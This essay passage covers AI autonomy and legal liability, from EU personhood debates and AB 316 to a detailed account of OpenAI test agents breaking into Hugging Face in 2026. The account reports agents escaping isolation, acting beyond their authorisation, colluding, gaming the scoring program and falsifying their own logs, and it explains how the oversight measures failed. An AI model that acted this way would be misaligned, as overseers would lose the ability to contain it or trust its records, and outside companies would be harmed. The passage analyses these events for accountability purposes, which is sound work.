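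The third step has a different flaw. People can know who made a robot, who bought it and who switched it on even if they can't foresee what it will do. It can be hard to prove which of them caused the harm, especially if several firms supplied the parts and one of those firms keeps updating the software. But that is a problem of evidence, and it would also arise with an opaque machine under constant human supervision. The MEPs had themselves noted that the law could hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable, without proof of fault.

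This is mixed evidence for the confusion claim. The MEPs opened their resolution with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem, which suggests that stories influenced them. But they did not attribute a will to robots, and a legal person does not need one, as limited companies show. They described machine autonomy correctly but drew a conclusion from it that holds only for people. Their proposal was about compensation, with little sign of fear.

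### The open letter and the end of the idea

In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing the proposal. More than 150 experts in fields such as robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it when it appeared in April, and RENFORCE Blog counted 257 signatories by 8 June. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes the signatories as calling the new status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blaming a perception of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". Their diagnosis is similar to Johnson and Verdicchio's, but they applied it to legislators rather than the public.

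The signatories argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model for robots. If robots had the status of human beings, they might acquire human rights, which the signatories thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. According to UP' Magazine's report of the letter, the signatories also rejected the company as a model because a company needs human beings to represent and direct it.

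The argument about rights is weak, because the MEPs had asked only for a status that would make robots liable. The New Technologies Formation pointed out that a legal personality could, in theory, consist of obligations alone. The signatories' better objection, reported in MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018), was that the status would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

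Suppose, for example, that one robot dog in a thousand will injure a child and each injury costs €60,000, an average of €60 per dog. A better sensor would prevent all the injuries and costs €40 per dog. A manufacturer that has to pay for the injuries will save money by fitting the sensor. Now suppose the law makes the dog liable instead, and requires the manufacturer only to buy each dog an insurance policy that pays up to €20,000. The policy costs about €20, so the manufacturer saves money by leaving the sensor out, and each injured child's family is left €40,000 short.

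In its November 2019 report, the New Technologies Formation applied similar reasoning to a driverless car. If the car were liable instead of its operator, somebody would have to insure it or give it assets. If the money ran out, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car. If the money were always enough, making the car a legal person would be a mere formality. The experts concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality. They thought people or companies had created nearly all the risks, and that new laws directed at people would deal with the rest better than a new kind of legal person could.

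*The Expert Group's report on liability for artificial intelligence* criticises this "radical exclusion of electronic personhood". The status might have one practical advantage, since a victim could claim against a single defendant instead of working out which of five firms was at fault. But legislators can achieve that without creating a new kind of person, by making all the firms jointly liable. The victim can then recover the full sum from any one of them, and the firms divide the cost among themselves.

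The MEPs proposed this rule for operators when they returned to the subject three and a half years later. In the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), they dropped the idea of electronic persons, writing that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". They said that harm done by such systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They still thought it might be impossible to trace a particular harmful action to a human input or a design decision, but they proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable anyway.

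The EU has since dealt with cases like the galloping dog in its Product Liability Directive, which was adopted in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The child's parents would still have to show that the dog was defective, and in most countries the manufacturer could escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A small part of Matthias's gap therefore remains, because the victim bears the loss when that defence succeeds.

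### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, set out on a page linked from the answer, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which hears small disputes.

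In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". This was his reading of the argument, and the airline may not have meant to go so far. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so it had to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

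An American appeal court had rejected a related excuse in 1972. The insurer State Farm blamed its computer for reinstating a lapsed car policy with cover for an accident that had already happened. The judges answered that computers operate only as their programmers direct: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." This is Samuel's view that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, a view that Matthias's learning lift calls into question.

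Rivers didn't need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer or whether anyone could have predicted it, and the airline gave him no evidence about how the chatbot worked. His reasoning required only that Air Canada had offered the chatbot to its customers and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The decision concerns a small sum and does not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that learned.

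### California's AB 316

California bars this defence in its Civil Code. The legislature passed Assembly Bill 316 in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The law removes one defence and leaves the others open. A defendant can still bring evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, and can argue that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, because the law doesn't make anyone liable by itself.

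If the injured child's parents sue the robot dog's manufacturer in California for negligence, AB 316 bars the manufacturer from arguing that the dog acted alone. But the manufacturer can still argue that no reasonable designer would have expected the dog to gallop, and if the jury agrees, the parents may well lose. Matthias's argument was about foreseeability, so AB 316 leaves his responsibility gap largely unchanged in negligence cases. The parents might do better by claiming that the dog was a defective product, since they would not have to prove carelessness.

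Courts will have to separate the defence that blames the AI for acting alone, which the law forbids, from the ordinary defence that the defendant could not have known what it would do, which the law allows. They have had little time to do so. A defendant might combine the two by saying, "The system did this by itself, and we could not have known that it would." A sensible court would ignore the first half of that statement and ask for proof of the second, such as records of the tests that the manufacturer ran.

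### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act

The California law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses very similar wording, defining an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after people start using it, but it does not have to.

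The Act's preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. It does not mention a will, interests or the ability to question a goal. The definition refers to a system's "objectives", which may be "explicit or implicit", but this need not mean that the system wants anything. An implicit objective can be one that nobody wrote down and that the system learned from its training examples.

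The Act does not cover every autonomous program. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have defined in full, and this would seem to leave out Johnson and Verdicchio's share-trading program.

The EU's legislators used nearly the same technical idea of autonomy as the MEPs had in 2017, but did not move towards a new legal status. The Act places its duties on people and organisations, chiefly the providers who develop AI systems and the deployers who use them. The extent of these duties depends mainly on the system's purpose. Providers and deployers have more duties for a program that sorts job applications than for a spam filter, even if the spam filter needs less supervision.

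### Artefacts that cause and people who intend

We can reject the excuse that the AI acted alone and still accept that it contributed to the result. In *AI, agency and responsibility* (2019), Johnson and Verdicchio distinguished the causal agency of artefacts, which contribute to what happens, from the intentional agency of people, who act to achieve their goals. They argued that when someone uses a technology, the user, the designer and the artefact bring about the result together, and they called this "triadic agency".

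Their main example is the Volkswagen fraud, which came to light in 2015. The company had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but in normal driving it let the cars emit far more than the law allowed. The drivers did not know. The software was essential to the fraud, since no employee could have sat in every car and worked the controls, but only people intended to deceive the regulators.

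Volkswagen's software was autonomous by Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, but that gave the company no excuse. The engineers could not predict when a particular car would next take a test, but they knew exactly what the software would do during the test.

The account is less helpful when nobody intended the harm. The designers of the galloping dog wanted its battery to last, the parents wanted a toy for their child, and the dog caused the injury without intending anything. Only people have intentions, so the dog can't be the culprit, but a court still has to decide whether the designers were careless and whether the family should bear the cost. To do that, it has to find out what the designers tested and what they knew when they sold the dog.

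## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Volkswagen's software did what its engineers intended, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something that nobody at OpenAI, their maker, had asked for. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot and Matthias's galloping dog, which are imaginary, these agents left investigators more than a thousand records of their actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Those records help show whether people who fear such agents are mistaking them for beings with a will.

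### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, to decide what safeguards the models needed. It gave each agent a task from a test called ExploitGym, which requires the agent to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, on isolated computers without internet access.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, whose platform AI researchers use to share models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the tests, so most took no part.

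Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an "autonomous AI agent system" carried out from start to finish. The company found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it saw no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. It suggested that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its restrictions or used a freely available model that had none. Either way, it assumed the attacker was human, much as Kasparov suspected a human player behind Deep Blue. Its staff used the word "autonomous" and still looked for a person, but they are experts. A reader's comment below the disclosure, "Literally the plot of terminator 2", fits the confusion claim better, though it may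 have been a joke.

OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI told the public about its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

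The break-in did limited harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems and replace many credentials. It said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with security tests. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said in November that no critical data had been stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

### Days of work without a person

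The agents and the share-trading program are both autonomous by Johnson and Verdicchio's definition. But the program makes one kind of decision and then stops, while the agents worked for hours or days without human intervention, chose each step based on the last one, and had tools they could use for almost any task on a computer.

METR's best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of this form:

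p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is 12 hours and β is 0.7, the model will complete about 89 per cent of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half, but about 20 per cent of those that take 48 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of roughly twelve hours. METR estimated a later Anthropic model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. These figures don't mean that a model runs unattended for that long, or that anyone should let it.

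How much people leave to an agent is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, grades agents by the user's role. The user may be an operator, who directs the work; a collaborator, who shares it; a consultant, who gives advice when the agent asks; an approver, who only signs off on important steps; or an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off. The paper treats the level as a design choice. A model with a 12-hour horizon can work under an approver while a much weaker one runs unsupervised.

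OpenAI's staff were observers at most in July, and they had not turned on the system that would have read the agents' reasoning for them. One agent took approval from another agent, whereas a scale based on the user's role assumes that approval comes from the user. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this agent hesitated before a step it recognised as unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

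### Tay and the programmed bounds

Johnson and Verdicchio used Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in March 2016 within a day of launching it, to show that learning machines stay within their programmed bounds. They pointed out that Tay learned slurs but not how to get into internet banking. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to get into accounts and systems they had no right to enter, which is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio said the chatbot would never do.

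Taken literally, their principle still holds, because the agents could only issue commands that a computer could carry out, and none of them invented a new kind of action. But that limit is very loose. An agent with just 20 commands can form 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, different sequences of ten. An engineer can check that each command is harmless by itself and still not know what ten of them will do together, just as a chess programmer who knows how every piece moves can't predict how a game will go.

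A machine may be able to do things its makers don't want it to do. Microsoft wanted Tay not to repeat slurs, and OpenAI wanted its agents to stay off the internet, work alone and leave other companies' systems untouched. Both Tay and the agents broke these limits. The worst Tay could do was publish an offensive sentence, so it only embarrassed Microsoft, but an agent with general-purpose tools can do much of what a skilled intruder can do.

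Designers can still enforce a limit by removing an agent's ability to cross it. Hugging Face would have been safe from the agents if their computers had had no possible connection to the outside world. OpenAI thought it had come close enough to this, but its barriers were partly software, and it was testing the agents on their ability to find weaknesses in software.

### What the agents were after

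OpenAI's first explanation of the attack was that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. METR instead thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out the hidden data by a shortcut, but they had read that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way.

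OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The answers the agents already had would have passed, so breaking into another company's systems did not raise their scores.

Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test, and neither involves hostility to Hugging Face or a wish to be free. OpenAI's figures suggest that the agents went to such lengths because many of the tasks were too hard for them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and some of the 198 tasks were probably impossible.

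The agents also did not look after themselves very well, contrary to what someone who imagines selfish machines would have predicted. Omohundro's robot protects its own future wins, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents, and believes the unauthorised messages began as a spillover from that training.

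The records show that at least some of the agents considered whether the attack was acceptable. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that it "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI later published extracts from the agents' reasoning, in which one agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then added that the goal was a solution. A few agents refused, and one wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

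Unlike the chess program, these agents could state a rule, apply it to what they were about to do, and keep or break it. That looks much more like Kant's idea of acting on a conception of a law, and it weakens Johnson and Verdicchio's neat contrast between a person who keeps a promise and everything else. But it doesn't show that the agents have a will, because a language model learns from human text, which includes many examples of people talking themselves into things, and its written reasoning may not be what determines its next step.

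People have good reason to worry whichever explanation is right. If an agent can write that an action is forbidden and then take it, its makers can't rely on telling it the rules.

Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found clear signs that this had succeeded in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it examined (about 7 per cent), though all the cases it saw were small tests. In the cases it examined, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and didn't mention deceiving people, but a supervisor who relied on the same records would also be misled.

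### The decisions at OpenAI

Johnson and Verdicchio would ask who built all this, who started it and who was watching. OpenAI answered much of that in its technical report of 26 August, which shows that the company had several chances to stop.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alarm were unaware of how much this mattered |
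| 27 June | An alert led investigators to agents taking an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained an administrator's powers over an internal service, which had then failed | Staff took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew of; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link with Hugging Face |

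Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Staff repaired what they thought was broken before restarting the tests, but the agents they restarted had just taken over part of the company's own infrastructure. Although warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, staff could have seen at the time that the agents might try again.

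OpenAI had earlier decided to run the tests without the safeguards it gives its customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a sensible way to measure a danger if the test environment is secure. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning and flags trouble, but had not connected it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

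OpenAI later put agents through the same test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and found that they could become over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. This strongly supports Johnson and Verdicchio's view that we should judge the whole system and not only the program, since the same model behaved very differently in a different set-up. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own experiment, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If 5 agents in 100 attacked before, 1 in 2,000 would attack afterwards, so a test with 20,000 agents would still produce about ten attackers.

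What the model learned in training is harder to attribute to anyone's decision. OpenAI found that, during one of the runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then rewarded some of this behaviour. The people who chose the tasks and the scoring did not intend to teach the model to cheat, and they did not see what they were rewarding until afterwards. Matthias had this sort of learning in mind, although in this case there were warnings that people could have followed up.

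The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Companies and regulators often treat a product's release as the point at which the public needs protection, but this model harmed Hugging Face without being released. Hugging Face had no say in any of the decisions in the table.

### Whether "rogue" hid the people

Reporters and politicians soon adopted the word "rogue". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, has a headline ending in "By Rogue AI Agents". The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) also uses the word. A Senate subcommittee called its hearing on 30 September "Rogue AI". The word suggests a creature that has rebelled against its master, and it leaves out the person who advised on 27 June that the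 test could continue.

A stronger case is AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an opinion piece from November. It stresses that no government ordered the attack and no human told the agents to do it, then asks what happens when the intruder is "the software itself". Both claims are true, but a reader could still think that the agents had started themselves.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied 31 texts by prominent commentators on AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT appeared. They argued that talk of AI as an agent hides the people who develop it and puts accountability out of reach. This is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness.

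In this case it mostly didn't come true. Senator Josh Hawley, who ran the "Rogue AI" hearing, had already written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to announce an investigation. At the hearing he asked why developers should not be liable for the damage their systems do: "if you break it, you pay for it." Altman had declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Toh (2026) also uses the word "rogue" in his title, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, and asks the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

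People called the agents rogue but still blamed OpenAI. Similarly, Dawtry and Callan's participants put a little more blame on the robot and no less on the manager. People could blame OpenAI only after it identified itself, because for five days nobody had known whose agents they were.

OpenAI's language is sometimes less clear than the headlines. One section of its August account is headed "A message board emerges", as if the board had appeared on its own. The heading conceals very little, because the same account lists the company's mistakes in some detail, including the missing monitors and the warning in May. But a company that gives a less candid account could easily use such phrases to hide its mistakes.

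Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also argue that when people treat AI as a force with its own direction, politics is reduced to reacting to it. This argument fits the aftermath better. Much of the discussion since July has been about better containment and who pays. But people also decide whether companies should build such agents this fast. The senators at the hearing disagreed about that, because some feared that slowing down would give China the lead.

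### A tool can get out of control

A year before the incident, the historian Yuval Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". In *AI is not an agent*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) called this a mistake. She argued that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and monitor and reflect on its actions, and that machines can't currently do this. She described AI as an advanced tool that people should keep firmly under their control and use for their own purposes.

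The July records make her claim about ability harder to defend. One agent divided work among hundreds of others for days, and several considered whether what they were doing was right. Even if the agents only produced text that resembled forethought and reflection, as a defender of the tool view could argue, that text was good enough to organise a large attack, and the distinction would not help a company that was targeted.

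Margaryan's view about responsibility is more convincing. A tool has a user who must answer for it, so calling the agents tools keeps attention on OpenAI. Unlike the agents, OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face, apologise in a way that mattered, and stand trial.

But "AI is a tool" and "AI should remain under human control" are separate claims, though people easily infer the second from the first. Tools often get out of control. A lorry with failed brakes is still a tool, and it still endangers anyone at the bottom of the hill. Margaryan says what our relation to AI ought to be, but whether engineers can keep it that way has to be tested.

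Warnings about loss of control concern what people can and can't prevent, so they don't depend on AI having a will either. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in September as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

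By the panel's definition, OpenAI lost control in July because it failed to constrain the agents. But it stopped the tests within about a day of noticing what the agents were doing, and none of them prevented it. For most of that time nobody was watching, a problem that is easier to fix than a machine people can't switch off. However, an attacker that can get into another company's systems in less than three days doesn't need to resist shutdown if its makers take eleven days to notice.

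Stuart Russell, who gave the example of a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computers. The technical report confirms that agents gained full administrator's powers over a research cluster on 19 July. Russell also asked how people can keep power over "entities far more powerful than ourselves". His point about July does not depend on that wording, which invites the confusion that Johnson and Verdicchio describe because it suggests a struggle between two sides that both want power.

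### Investigators, safeguards and lawsuits

METR's inquiry was unusual because OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand complete records, but it had considerable limits. Three investigators had six days on the premises, and they needed AI agents, which they called often unreliable, to get through the material. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove confidential information. METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note saying so. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the best evidence on that comes from OpenAI itself.

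METR wants independent investigators to look into such causes as well, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI took a step towards this in November, when it agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training that had rewarded the cheating.

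OpenAI also paused some training, isolated its test computers more strictly, and began to require monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It is training agents to say that a task is broken or to stop safely, instead of trying ever riskier ways to finish. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

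If California's attorney general is right, the new arrangements worked only in part. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the lawsuit he filed on 16 November. It alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitors detected this within minutes, whereas detection in July had taken days. But a person still had to stop the run, and it continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

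The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the state also accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. The state wants penalties and a court order. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls that case "completely without merit". AB 316 rules out the defense that the AI acted on its own, so the argument is likely to be about what OpenAI knew and did.

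Two days after the state sued, OpenAI disclosed another incident. An agent had written programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to someone with no right to see it, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions, but isn't certain.
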